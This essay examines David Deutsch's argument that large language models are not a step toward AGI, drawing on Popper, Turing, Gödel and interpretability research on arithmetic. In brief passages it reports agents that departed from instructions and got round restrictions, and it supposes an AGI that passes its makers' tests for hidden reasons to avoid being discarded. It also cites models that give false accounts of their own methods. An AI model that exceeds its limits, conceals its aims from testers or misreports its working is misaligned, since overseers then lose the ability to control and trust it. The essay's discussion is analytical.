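# David Deutsch's view that large language models are not a step toward AGI

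## What Deutsch means by AGI and what he has said about ChatGPT

David Deutsch is a British physicist at the University of Oxford and a founder of the theory of quantum computing. In his two books for general readers, *The Fabric of Reality* and *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that only the laws of physics limit the growth of knowledge. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, and rivals such as Anthropic's Claude run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs that a developer trains on huge amounts of text to continue text, and then trains further to answer requests and carry out tasks. Since ChatGPT's release, interviewers have repeatedly asked Deutsch whether such programs bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) nearer. He finds LLMs very useful and expects them to improve, and he thinks AGI is certainly possible, but he doesn't think improvements in LLMs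 will lead to it.

Part of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Many people in the AI industry call a system AGI once it matches human performance across most tasks. Deutsch reserves the term for a program that can create new explanations of any kind, as humans can. An explanation in this sense is an account of what is there, how it works and why, which is more than a correct answer or an accurate prediction. So two people could agree about everything a machine has done and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. The dispute is also about what the machines can do, because Deutsch has said that he would be wrong if large language models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers. In November 2026 a proof made with Claude appeared. How much this counts against his view depends on what the view consists of. He built it largely from the work of the philosopher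 Karl Popper and the mathematician Alan Turing.

### Knowledge as guesswork

Deutsch explained what he takes from Popper in *David Deutsch and Naval Ravikant*, a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss. In his view, knowledge starts with a problem, by which he means an apparent conflict between ideas that someone already holds. The person guesses at ways to resolve it (conjecture) and tries to eliminate the bad guesses by argument and test (criticism). Like Popper, Deutsch rejects the common view that scientists start by observing, then generalise from their observations and grow surer as the observations accumulate. He thinks nobody can observe without some prior idea of what to look at and what an instrument's reading means.

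When a laboratory experiment gives an unexpected reading, the physicist guesses that somebody forgot to plug something in, or that a transistor is faulty, and checks. Almost the last thing anyone guesses is that the laws of physics are different. Deutsch thinks this is right, because with only one theory available, the sensible response to an anomaly is to suspect the apparatus. An experiment can count against a theory once somebody has thought of a rival to it, but it can't supply the rival.

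An example from the history of crystals helps show what Deutsch wants from an explanation. The faces of a crystal meet at certain angles, and someone who measured thousands of specimens could predict the angles of the next one very well. The explanation is that crystals consist of atoms stacked in particular ways. People came up with it before anyone had seen an atom, and atoms don't appear in any table of angles.

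Deutsch applies the same account to learning. In the AI company Sana's podcast interview *The beginning of infinity*, which shares its title with his book, he rejected the idea that one person can pour knowledge into another, which Popper called the bucket theory of the mind. In his view, a listener has to guess what the speaker means, using the speaker's words and behaviour only as clues, so no two people end up with quite the same version of their native language. His doubts about LLMs start from this view, since developers make them by fitting them to existing text.

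### The program nobody knows how to write

In 1936 Turing described a single machine that can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough memory and time, a property called Turing universality. Deutsch adds a premise from physics, which he defended in a 1985 paper, that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Since a brain is a finite physical system, some program can do whatever a brain does when it thinks. This is why he told Ferriss that "Turing settled this issue".

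He gave a shorter version of the argument with Sana. A person can work through the steps of any program by mental arithmetic, so a brain can do at least what a universal computer does. No model of computation is more powerful than that, so a brain can't do more. Brains, chess engines and LLMs are therefore equal in hardware, and whatever sets a human apart must be in the program.

Some philosophers object that a simulation is not the real thing, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. This objection may be strong against claims about consciousness, but it is weaker against Deutsch's claim about AGI. His criterion is creating explanations, and an explanation worked out by a simulated physicist is no worse than one from a real physicist.

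Universality guarantees that an AGI program is possible but doesn't show how to write it. Turing expected thinking machines by the year 2000, on computers with about a billion bits of memory, or roughly 125 megabytes. Deutsch thinks Turing mistakenly took universality to be nearly enough to guide the programming. He is inclined to agree with Turing about the memory, though, and doubts that an AGI will need much computing power. He told Ferriss that it will need "a new philosophical theory" of what the program is supposed to do. If AGI requires a new idea, a bigger data centre can't supply it, which explains why he sees so little progress toward AGI in the growth of LLMs.

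But an LLM is also a program on a universal computer, and Turing's result doesn't rule out that training will find the program nobody knows how to write. Biological evolution produced human creativity without a theory of it, and by Deutsch's own account selected it for a different use from its present one. He told Sana that creativity evolved because it helped our ancestors pick up culture from one another, and that they only rarely used it to improve anything. So such a program can come into existence without a theory. Deutsch needs a further argument that the kind of training LLMs get will not do what evolution did. That argument has to come from the Popperian side of his view, because universality doesn't settle the question.

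### Persons

Deutsch calls anything that can create explanations in this open-ended way a person. Humans are persons, and AGIs and intelligent extraterrestrials would be too. He also calls a person a "universal explainer", meaning an entity that can in principle understand anything that can be understood. In *The Deutsch Files I*, Naval Ravikant asked him about superintelligence, and he replied that no level beyond this exists, because whatever a supposed superintelligence did would be a computation. Humans, he said, could in principle trace that computation down to its elementary steps and then build back up to an explanation.

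The second half of that is more of a leap than the first, because a person can follow a program step by step without understanding it. Deutsch also needs the claim that there is no limit to what humans can explain, which he bases on his theory of knowledge. The claim is about what humans can understand, not how quickly. He told Sana that an AGI on faster hardware would think faster, and added that a human can have a faster computer too.

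This notion of a person has little to do with accomplishment. Deutsch counts *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals as people because he thinks they could not have made their tools without explanatory knowledge, although their technology barely changed over hundreds of thousands of years. In his sense, a gardener who works out what the garden should be while digging it is creating knowledge, but somebody adding 357 to 753 is not. So early humans who improved their campfire once in many generations would qualify as general intelligences, while a program that outscored every living human on a set of exams might not. This is perverse if "AGI" is used in the industry's sense, but it is the point of Deutsch's concept, which he takes to mark a difference in kind.

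Deutsch also draws moral and legal conclusions from his definition of AGI. He thinks an AGI would have rights, and that treating it as a slave would be a catastrophic mistake. The first thing it owned would be the computer it ran on. It would not usually want to clone itself, and would need the consent of the next computer's owner to do so. Having AGIs would bring the same benefit as having more people, but he told Sana that the world already has billions of people and wastes most of their creativity.

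### From 2022 to "my view is unchanged"

Deutsch's first recorded comment on AGI after ChatGPT's release was a post on X on 3 December 2022, three days later, that did not mention the chatbot. Deutsch (2022) wrote that the key to AGI would have to be "something well-defined yet informal". He granted that this sounds like a contradiction, because "well-defined" has come to mean something like "axiomatically defined".

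The remark helps explain how, in later interviews, Deutsch could expect a theory of something he considers undefinable. He told Ravikant that creativity, knowledge and explanation are impossible to define, since a definition would confine them to a formal system. Yet when Sana's interviewers asked what a sign of approaching AGI would look like, he said it would be a theory, published in a book or a paper, of what characterises general intelligence. He seems to have in mind something like Darwin's theory of natural selection, which anyone can state in a paragraph and which doesn't rely on axioms. It's a reasonable hope, but a computer program is completely formal, and he doesn't say in these remarks how such a theory would be turned into one.

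In the Ferriss interview, released on 23 March 2023, Ravikant asked whether self-improving AGI had arrived. Deutsch answered that he didn't think anyone was near it, adding "I'd love to be wrong about that". He called AI a wonderful technology that would go a lot further, but said it "has nothing to do with AGI" and is "in many ways the opposite" of it. His reason was that engineers improve an AI by ruling things out. A better chess program excludes more losing moves, and a better chatbot excludes more replies that are ungrammatical, irrelevant to the question or offensive. With an AGI, the programmer would want to be able to show that the AGI could produce any output, including none at all, since a person may refuse to answer.

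Taken literally, this contrast doesn't separate the two. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and in the standard design none of those probabilities is exactly zero. If the program draws at random from the full range, it could in principle produce any text. So could a program that typed at random, which nobody would call a person. Deutsch told Ferriss that the contrast was hand-waving, and then improved it. An AGI would also discard possibilities all the time, he said, by criticising bad explanations, but the standards it used would themselves be open to criticism, and so would the standards for judging those. A chess program does not evaluate whether a good game is preferable to a win. This version is much better because it distinguishes the two by whether a program can revise its own aims and standards, rather than by how many outputs it can produce.

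Six days after the Ferriss episode, according to upcarta's *David Deutsch* page, which copies and dates the post, Deutsch wrote "Not signing" on X about an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Deutsch complained that it "implicitly confuses AI with AGI". He also expected the problems to be the same or worse after six months, with half a year of benefits lost, possibly including lives. He said it was unknowable whether the effects would be as profound as many people thought. His concern that a delay might lose lives suggests that he did not consider LLMs a dead end.

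In April he discussed the limits of LLMs, and why he doesn't regard the Turing test as a test, with the podcaster Lulie Tanett (2023), in *AGI (with David Deutsch)*. A listener's comment under the episode recalls that the call cut out as Deutsch was giving his opinion of why ChatGPT could not do the routine "hackwork" that fills most of a programmer's job. If the listener remembered correctly, Deutsch was judging a tool's usefulness, and coding agents have since made that judgement out of date. This would be one more sign that he underestimated what a program can do without being an AGI, but it would not show that he was wrong about AGI.

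In *The Deutsch Files I*, Deutsch told Ravikant and Brett Hall, who hosts a podcast about Deutsch's books, that fundamentally "my view is unchanged". The conversation is undated, but he mentions having had ChatGPT "since March" and using it with the image generator DALL-E, which points to late 2023. He said that he used ChatGPT many times a day and was still finding new uses for it, called it "incredibly useful", and admitted he had thought so good a chatbot was decades away. But he did not trust it, because it was often wrong and sure of itself, and he said one couldn't rely on it "even slightly". He also did not think it was becoming intelligent. Other people took the sudden jump in quality as a sign that it had crossed a threshold, but he compared the jump to switching to an electric car and finding all the acceleration one could want.

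His main example from those months is good evidence about ChatGPT as it was in 2023, but poor evidence about LLMs in general. He had asked for a photorealistic picture of Socrates among his friends, with the young Plato tall and built like a wrestler. ChatGPT first gave him a black-and-white image with Socrates on a kind of throne. When he asked for changes, it made Plato bare-chested and left him that way despite several requests to clothe him. Deutsch said that even the worst human artist would understand such an instruction. But ChatGPT at that time passed its picture requests to DALL-E, a separate program, so the language model may not have been at fault, and later image generators follow corrections of this sort far better.

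The mistaken forecast is harder to dismiss, though it doesn't refute Deutsch's theory, which contains no estimate of how well a program without creativity can converse. For the same reason, his expectations about what LLMs will never do are guesses he adds to the theory, and he had already seen one such guess turn out wrong by decades.

### "A great direction"

According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a test for AGI to Deutsch on 24 September 2025, asking him about a future model that solved quantum gravity. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch replied that human thinking is primarily about "choosing motivations".

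In the Sana interview, probably from the same month, Deutsch explained most clearly how he can praise LLMs and still deny that they are a step toward AGI. He estimated that he now wrote perhaps twice as fast as he had before LLMs. He complained that people think he is down on them because he keeps saying they are nothing like an AGI. He thinks they are going in "a great direction" and will go further, but that this direction is "almost the opposite" of the AGI direction.

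Deutsch thinks LLMs will greatly increase the rate of progress if people use them sanely, and he groups them with printing, computers and the internet. His objection therefore differs from the familiar complaints that LLMs are bad at their work or have stopped improving. Printing transformed the growth of knowledge, but improving the press did not bring anyone closer to building an author. People spend much of their time on work that needs no creativity, and a tool that takes over that work leaves them more time for creative work, so Deutsch can welcome each new model without changing his mind about AGI. When a model does something earlier ones couldn't, that is evidence against a critic who predicted a plateau, but it challenges Deutsch's view only if he thinks the achievement required the ability to create explanations.

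Deutsch's claim that AI and AGI are opposites is weaker than his claim that they are different. If they are simply different technologies, as he told Ferriss, then progress in one does not advance the other, which is enough to support his view that LLMs are not a step toward AGI. If they are opposites, each better LLM is further from being a person than the one before. The only argument he has offered for this is the one about ruling out outputs, which he himself called hand-waving. His hedges, "in many ways" and "almost", suggest that he knows this claim is weaker.

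On 30 July 2026 Deutsch was the speaker at a small-group discussion in the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme, which examines where AI is heading and briefs decision makers on it. The title, "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence", suggests that he still saw the problem as the paradigm itself rather than the shortcomings of any particular model. This was more than three months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so he was not responding to it.

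## Why he says a language model creates no new explanations

Deutsch hasn't set out his case against LLMs as a formal argument, but what he told Ravikant and Sana's interviewers amounts to this:

1. To create an explanation, someone has to conjecture an idea that existing ideas don't already contain, and then improve it by criticism.
2. Developers train an LLM to fit text that people have already written, and the model only applies and recombines what it took from that text.
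3. Applying and recombining existing ideas is not conjecture, however surprising the results and however much data and computing power go into it.
4. Therefore an LLM creates no new explanations, and more training of the same kind won't change that.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the premise most open to doubt is that an LLM only applies and recombines what people have written. An LLM develops its methods during training, without a programmer writing them, and according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), even the developers don't understand how a model does most of what it does. Using ChatGPT didn't change Deutsch's view, but researchers have since studied the inner workings of such models, and their findings test this premise more directly than conversations with a chatbot can.

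### Surprise and new meanings

In the conversation with Naval Ravikant, Brett Hall asked why GPT-4, which was clearly improving, wasn't becoming more like a person. Deutsch replied that he saw no creativity in it. People had told him that ChatGPT must be creative because it did things they hadn't predicted, but he pointed out that a pair of dice is unpredictable too. The bare-chested Plato had surprised Deutsch, but he took it as a sign that ChatGPT hadn't understood the request, since a human artist would make different mistakes.

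One of Deutsch's remarks suggests why he thinks even a botched picture is evidence about creativity. He doesn't expect chatbots to become steadily more human until they hit a ceiling. "Every point is a growth point", he said, meaning that creativity could take off from any level of ability, so its absence should show in small tasks as well as large ones. This creates a problem for his argument, because image generators now handle corrections like the one about Plato's clothes. If the failure was evidence that the program didn't understand, the later success is some evidence that its successors do. He could deny that the success is evidence of understanding, but then the failure would be weak evidence too.

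Deutsch has a better argument against the idea that a program could be creative just by combining words. Ravikant had suggested this to him, on the grounds that human language might already contain everything possible in human society. Deutsch replied that the words "evolution", "natural" and "selection" all existed before Darwin, but Darwin gave them a new meaning, and with that meaning anyone can state the solution to an ancient problem in a paragraph. People had been searching for the idea for a century, including Darwin's grandfather Erasmus, who used "evolution" to mean only gradual change, as opposed to creation. A program that combined the words available in 1800 could have printed the phrase "natural selection", but nobody would have learned Darwin's theory from it.

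A defender of recombination can point out that Darwin recombined meanings as well as words. He joined the selection that pigeon breeders practise to Thomas Malthus's point that populations outgrow their food. But he could have joined countless other pairs of ideas, and nearly all of them would have explained nothing. The defender still has to explain how Darwin arrived at a good one.

Deutsch argues that Darwin didn't arrive at his theory by searching. *On the Origin of Species* is somewhere among all possible hundred-page books, but nobody could find it by going through them. Deutsch recalled a footnote in Charles Kittel's textbook *Thermal Physics*, called something like "the meaning of never", about the old claim that monkeys at typewriters would eventually type Shakespeare. Kittel argued that they never would, and a rough calculation shows why. With 26 letters and a space, there are about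 10¹⁴³ different strings of 100 characters. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had typed a billion such strings every second since the Big Bang, the chance that any of them had typed a particular sentence of that length would still be less than one in 10³⁶.

This rules out blind search, but an LLM doesn't search blindly, because training has concentrated its probabilities on the minute fraction of strings that make sense. Deutsch conceded that the universe could probably get "quite near" a page of Darwin if it used ChatGPT. But he guessed that if ChatGPT were given Darwin's first sentence and told to continue in the style of a nineteenth-century scientist, it would write a page of good English that "didn't say a single thing more than that first sentence". He said he would try it. However, Darwin's book is in the training data of any large model, so a page full of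 content might come from memory. A fair test needs a problem that nobody has solved, so the AI proofs of 2026 matter more to his case than any imitation of Darwin could.

### Learning from a failed guess

Deutsch added that a bold conjecture usually fails, and that a creative person then uses the failure to make a better one. He said this too was missing from existing systems. That was a fair description of ChatGPT in 2023, since several rounds of correction had got him no nearer to a clothed Plato, but it is out of date for current systems. A coding agent runs the program it has written, gets an error message, changes its approach and tries again, sometimes for hours. The model produces each new attempt from text that includes the record of the previous failure.

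This leaves a narrower claim. In standard use the model itself doesn't change during this work, so it keeps what it learned only while the record is in its context. The agent is also usually trying to pass a test that someone else supplied, whereas a scientist whose guesses keep failing may decide that the question was wrong.

Training might seem to involve conjecture and criticism, because the network produces an answer, receives a measure of its error, and adjusts. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied a case where this process fails in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* They trained small transformers (the type of network behind LLMs) to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers and give the answer directly. The networks got less than 1% right. They learned the digits at the two ends of the answer first but never learned most of the middle ones, which depend on many pairs of digits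 and on what carries over from earlier columns. Errors in the middle digits kept producing adjustments, but the adjustments didn't fix them, and a larger, 12-layer network failed in the same way.

The researchers worked out what was missing. They gave the network an extra task during training, predicting the running sum that each digit comes from, and it learned to multiply. This illustrates the difference Deutsch has in mind. The training procedure used the error only to choose the direction of the next small adjustment, while the researchers used it to find out why the adjustments were failing. But a single example with tiny networks doesn't show that training at a much larger scale always gets stuck.

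### Does a model know what multiplication is?

Ravikant described a view he had heard from AI researchers, that with enough computing power a model stops memorising sums and builds an internal circuit for addition, which then works for longer and longer numbers. Deutsch disagreed. He compared the model to students who practise for maths tests until they have a feel for them and "don't learn any maths that way". He said the model doesn't learn to execute an algorithm, and certainly doesn't learn the four-digit procedure from knowing the three-digit one. He added that it never knows what multiplication is. It can give an encyclopedia-style definition, he said, but it won't do what the definition describes when told to, unless somebody explains the task in another way.

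If the claim is about performance, it no longer holds for later models. In the informal test *Are LLMs any good at mental math*, 50 models multiplied pairs of increasingly long numbers. OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, got everything right except the last problem, 987,654,321 times 123,456,789. In *LLM Mental Math*, the version updated on 15 June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 solved all seven problems in all five attempts. A model might have memorised the last product, which is a well-known curiosity, but the seven-digit one before it isn't well known.

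A correct answer doesn't show how it was reached, however, and Deutsch's claim was mostly about method. Anthropic's researchers traced part of what happened inside a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the answer and one that worked out its last digit, which together gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do them internally without explanations to imitate.

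The model's false account of its method fits Deutsch's view, since the model was repeating an existing explanation in a suitable place. That isn't conclusive, because people also describe their own mental processes badly, and a native speaker who can't state a rule of grammar may still follow it. Apparently nobody taught the model to add by combining an estimate with a last digit, so training produced a method that went beyond copying the textbook one. This is awkward for Deutsch because it weakens the claim that an LLM only applies and recombines what people have written. It doesn't show that the model created an explanation, though, because a method can work without anyone, including its user, knowing why, as wings did when they evolved.

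In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) came closest to confirming Deutsch's comparison with the students. They examined four LLMs doing short sums in all four operations and found that the models used a "bag of heuristics", which is very like having a feel for sums, rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table. For 226 minus 68, one artificial neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range a little more likely. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and their small contributions add up in favour of 158.

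But Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something more orderly in three mid-sized LLMs. The models represented numbers as points on a helix, or spiral, and added two numbers by combining their positions, much as you add hours by turning the hand of a clock. When the researchers altered these representations, the answers changed as their account predicted. This is closer to the circuit Ravikant described. The two findings may be compatible, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could also describe the behaviour of individual neurons in terms of the helix.

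Training can also produce something very close to long multiplication. Besides the networks that got stuck, Bai and colleagues studied one that was first trained on examples with the working written out. Each stage of training removed a little more of the working, until only the question and answer remained. The network got every four-digit multiplication right. Internally, it multiplied pairs of digits, stored the products at earlier positions in the text, and retrieved them later. So Deutsch was wrong if he meant that such networks can't learn an algorithm, although in this case people had supplied the steps.

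*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) also provides a fairly direct test of his remark that a model can define multiplication but won't carry it out. The researchers had three small LLMs multiply two-digit numbers by writing out the long method. While a model was writing, they changed one of the intermediate results by a few units. If the model was really adding up what it had written, its final sum would change by the same amount. They then used the results to train a detector that could judge other cases. By this measure Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, followed its written steps about two-thirds of the time. In 24% of cases its working was coherent but it got the answer another way. Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, followed the steps in only 38% of cases. Further training made the models follow their written steps more often. These results don't fit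 a flat claim that models won't carry out a procedure they can state, because models do so to varying degrees and can improve.

A network's design greatly affects whether it can learn to multiply short numbers and then multiply long ones. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, laid out the digits of two binary numbers as a grid, so that every step of long multiplication involved only neighbouring cells. A tiny network with 321 adjustable parameters learned the rule from examples of up to six binary digits, then made no errors in tests with up to 4,096 digits. It was not an LLM, and Wei had used the correct rule to generate the training examples. In the same set-up, small transformers learned the individual steps perfectly but failed when repeating them on longer numbers, which is roughly the weakness Deutsch described.

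Wei's network has the algorithm that Deutsch said ChatGPT lacked, but nobody would say it knows what multiplication is. It doesn't know, for example, that multiplication gives the area of a field. A person can understand multiplication and still get the product of two nine-digit numbers wrong. Executing the algorithm is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding, so Deutsch's arithmetic example can't settle whether a model understands anything.

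Other results from Anthropic bear more directly on his statement that ChatGPT has no understanding at all. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude first activated an internal representation of Texas and then reached Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the answer became Sacramento. In another experiment, Claude selected "rabbit" as a rhyme before it began the line that would end with it. These models evidently do more than find a word that tends to come next. But people already knew that Austin is the capital of Texas, and Deutsch can accept the finding as a description of how a program applies existing knowledge. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts.

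### The argument from Gödel

Deutsch told Ravikant that nobody can define creativity because a precise definition would let somebody set up a formal system, with fixed axioms and fixed rules for deriving things from them. A program that met the definition could never produce anything outside that system, but creativity does exactly that.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a machine could list, contains statements about numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. Deutsch used this theorem as an example. He said that a system whose knowledge of arithmetic came only from Peano's axioms, the standard axioms, could never produce the theorem, because it involves going outside the axioms and explaining something about them.

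Taken literally, this is wrong. Logicians can write Gödel's theorem as a statement about numbers, and Peano's axioms can prove it in that form. If the axioms are consistent, they can't prove the particular sentence Gödel constructed. A weaker version of Deutsch's point still holds. A machine that printed every consequence of the axioms would eventually print the formal version of the theorem, but nothing would distinguish it from countless other formulas as being about the limits of proof. Somebody had to think of letting numbers stand for statements and proofs. Deutsch also observes that mathematicians recognised Gödel's and Turing's arguments as genuine proofs, although the two men had in effect introduced a new account of what a proof is.

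The argument's main difficulty is that it also applies to people. On Deutsch's own view, the brain is a universal computer running a program. If running a program confined a thinker to one formal system in the way he describes, Gödel couldn't have discovered Gödel's theorem. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have used Gödel's result to argue that the mind is not a computer, but Deutsch can't agree with them without giving up his case that AGI is possible. He has to hold that some programs can go beyond any framework they start with, so he can't rule out LLMs just because they are programs.

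Gödel's theorem is about systems that only derive consequences from consistent axioms. A program that guesses can escape this limit, because it can adopt a new axiom on a hunch and drop it later if it causes trouble. This fits Deutsch's Popperian view of people, who also guess and make mistakes. But ChatGPT isn't a consistent system of this kind either, and Deutsch himself complained about how often it was wrong. Gödel's theorem therefore can't be what stops it from being creative, though making errors doesn't make it creative either.

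In the Sana interview, Gustav Söderström, co-president of Spotify, asked Deutsch whether the brain runs a different program from the computer's, or whether something arises in humans that doesn't arise in a program. Deutsch said that the difference is in the program and that nothing extra arises in humans. He said an AGI would be a kind of program that nobody yet understands "even in principle".

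This is consistent and avoids the difficulty about Gödel, but it doesn't prove that an LLM isn't that kind of program. If nobody knows what distinguishes such programs, nobody can settle the matter by inspecting an LLM. Deutsch could reply that people knew a stone wasn't alive long before they had a theory of life. But an LLM that talks, plans a rhyme and corrects its own code is a harder case than a stone, and a theory of life would have helped greatly with harder cases such as viruses. Without a theory of what distinguishes these programs, his denial is a conjecture about LLMs. That is respectable by his own standards, and critics are entitled to test it against what LLMs do.

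### Söderström's objection

Söderström had already offered a rival conjecture in the same interview, which the page for Sana's *Strange Loop Podcast* dates to 3 September 2025. He said that many people could no longer tell an LLM's output from a human's, so either the program does what we do or engineers have found another way to get the same results. He argued that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler explanation, favours the first possibility, because engineers had more or less copied the biological neuron.

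Deutsch didn't accept that an LLM's output resembles ours in the way that matters, which is creating knowledge. He told Sana that humans do a great deal that creates no knowledge, such as remembering things, applying what they already know, and mental arithmetic, which he called mindless. An LLM can match people at all of these without creating knowledge, the one thing that, in his view, makes them people.

 

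The resemblance also has a simpler explanation than Söderström's. Artificial neurons are only loosely like biological ones, but developers train LLMs on an enormous amount of human writing and reward them for continuing it as a human would. This training would produce human-looking output whatever went on inside. Claude's addition is a small example, because it gave the answer and explanation a schoolchild would give but had used a different method.

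Deutsch has a further reason to doubt that the two processes are the same, which is how people learn. Earlier in the interview, Deutsch agreed when Söderström himself summed up his theory of why creativity evolved, saying that someone who grasps the explanation of a behaviour needs only a few examples of it. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words used to train an LLM. Part of that difference may be due to abilities that evolved in the child's brain, so it doesn't prove that only the child conjectures. But it does make "it does what we do" a less simple explanation than it first appears.

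If most of what people say and do is uncreative, as Deutsch replies, then most of it can't serve as evidence that they are creative. He still needs to name an achievement that would count as evidence of creativity in a machine. In his conversation with Ravikant, he gave the example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

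## Choosing one's own problems, and how a general intelligence would be recognised

The second part of Deutsch's case against LLMs is about who chooses the problem. A machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis would be solving a problem somebody else had chosen, since Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859. The Decoder quotes Deutsch as saying that human thinking is mainly a matter of choosing motivations, rather than mechanically turning them into actions, or "prompts into output".

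This follows from Popper's account of knowledge, in which thinking starts with a problem, and a problem is a conflict between ideas that somebody already holds. On that account, a program with no concerns of its own has nothing to make guesses about. In the conversation with Naval Ravikant, Brett Hall imagined a future ChatGPT in a robot that wanders about gathering data. He asked who would prompt it, and how it would know which data were relevant. This reminded Deutsch of a lecture in which Popper told his audience "Observe" and then waited, though nobody can follow that instruction without first deciding what to look for.

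Taken literally, Hall's question is easy to answer. An LLM waits for a prompt because developers built the product that way, and a programmer can feed its output back to it so that it continues with nobody present. A user can also tell it to find an interesting problem in biology and work on it, which leaves the choice of problem to the model. People don't choose all their motivations either. Hunger comes from their genes, and many doctoral students get their research problem from a supervisor.

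So it can't matter much where a motivation came from. Deutsch's remarks to Ravikant about employment suggest a better criterion. He thinks an employer should propose a task, and the employee should be free to reply that it sounds good but wouldn't work. Such an employee has taken on somebody else's aim but can still criticise it, whereas a chess program can't criticise the aim of winning. An LLM can write a criticism of the task a user gives it. But Deutsch's definition of a person doesn't settle whether such criticism ever leads an LLM to replace an aim it acquired in training with a better one, because that depends on how LLMs work.

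### Creativity and disobedience

Hall connected creativity with disobedience, arguing that a physicist who wants to improve on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, has to reject some part of it. Deutsch agreed, and said that physicists find out how disobedient they are being when they submit their work to referees, which he compared to handing a teacher the wrong essay.

Disobedience of this kind requires understanding. When Deutsch described how ChatGPT had ignored his corrections to the picture of Socrates, Hall joked that it was disobedient, and Deutsch answered, "If only." Deutsch had also ordered ChatGPT to disobey him, and he said it tried to obey without understanding what he was asking. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the order is paradoxical. Anyone who disobeys it has done what it says, so a sensible person might be just as puzzled.

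Refusing a request doesn't meet Deutsch's criterion either. Chatbots often refuse to help with something dangerous, but they do so because their developers trained them to. In 2026 AI agents also sometimes departed from their instructions, and Jerry Kaplan discussed these "rogue-agent incidents" with Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. Such departures alone wouldn't meet the criterion, because an agent may misread an instruction, or get round a restriction as the quickest way to finish its task, without questioning the task itself.

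Hall also imagined that OpenAI's programmers had produced a ChatGPT that refused to chat. He thought it might well be an AGI, but that they would throw it away as a failed program. "Because how could you test it?" Deutsch replied. Programmers test a chatbot by giving it tasks and comparing its answers with the ones they want. A program that preferred to work on something else would score zero, and so would one that had crashed. Training would also gradually remove any tendency to withhold the wanted answers, because it rewards giving them.

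The example shows that a program could fail every test of usefulness and still be intelligent. It doesn't show that training must eliminate an AGI. People sit exams they consider pointless because they want the qualification, and an AGI that wanted to avoid being discarded might likewise decide to chat. It would then pass the programmers' tests for its own reasons, which the tests wouldn't reveal. Silence isn't evidence of intelligence either. A broken machine produces as little as a worker on strike, and we can distinguish them because the worker can explain the strike.

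Deutsch doesn't want developers to train disobedience out of an AGI. The editor who introduced his essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) described it as a plea to leave AGI free to conjecture, and added that several other contributors to the book would consider this dangerous. If Deutsch is right, no AGI can be guaranteed to keep to its makers' aims, because a program that couldn't question those aims wouldn't be an AGI.

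### Why he doesn't accept the Turing test

In 1950 Turing described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Many people have since treated success in the game as the test of whether a machine thinks. Deutsch told Sana that Turing never intended it as a test of AGI. He sees it as an "intuition pump", a thought experiment meant to expose an inconsistency in the belief that machines could never think. People who hold that belief accept that other people think, largely because of what those people say, so they need a reason to reject the same evidence from a machine.

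Deutsch thinks Turing would have accepted at once that an AGI could fail the imitation game and that something that isn't an AGI could pass it. He is right about the first claim. Turing wrote in the same paper that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and an AGI that didn't care to imitate a human would fail too. The second claim is more doubtful as history, because Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the question of how they would do in the game.

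Turing's intentions don't settle whether the test is a good one. The interrogator judges only whether the machine's messages are like a person's, and training an LLM on a vast amount of human writing would produce that likeness whether or not the LLM could create explanations. Before machines could learn from so much text, the test was harder to pass without thinking.

### A sign that wouldn't be in the machine

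Deutsch told Sana's interviewers that the sign of AGI would be a published theory and "wouldn't be in the machine". He imagined a paper whose author says that intelligence is really about something other than what people have always thought. Any program with the property the author described would be an AGI. He said he wants to see this theory more than he wants to see an AGI, which would be "just a person".

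His reason goes back to *Creative blocks*, an essay from long before ChatGPT, in which he wrote that what distinguishes human brains "cannot be specified" as other attributes of programs can. Programmers test software against a specification, such as that a payroll program must pay everyone the right amount on the right day. Nobody can write such a specification for creativity, so a programmer has nothing to check an AGI against. With an explanation of how creativity works, people would know what to look for in the program itself.

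But people recognised each other as thinkers without having a theory of thinking, and Deutsch does something similar when he counts *Homo erectus* as people because of their tools. He told Sana that this technology had too many parts that had to fit together and be used correctly to have come from genes alone. He has no theory of how its makers created explanations, and he can't question them. The same kind of inference could apply to something a machine made.

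A published theory also can't be the only possible sign because training might hit on an AGI program by luck, much as evolution did, and the AGI would then exist before anyone could write the paper. Deutsch's answer makes more sense in context. He had just said that nobody understands this kind of program and that he saw no sign that anyone soon would, and Joel Hellermark, Sana's founder, asked what a sign would be. A theory would be the sign that people were about to build an AGI on purpose, but this answer leaves open how they would recognise one they had built by accident.

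### The question in Berlin

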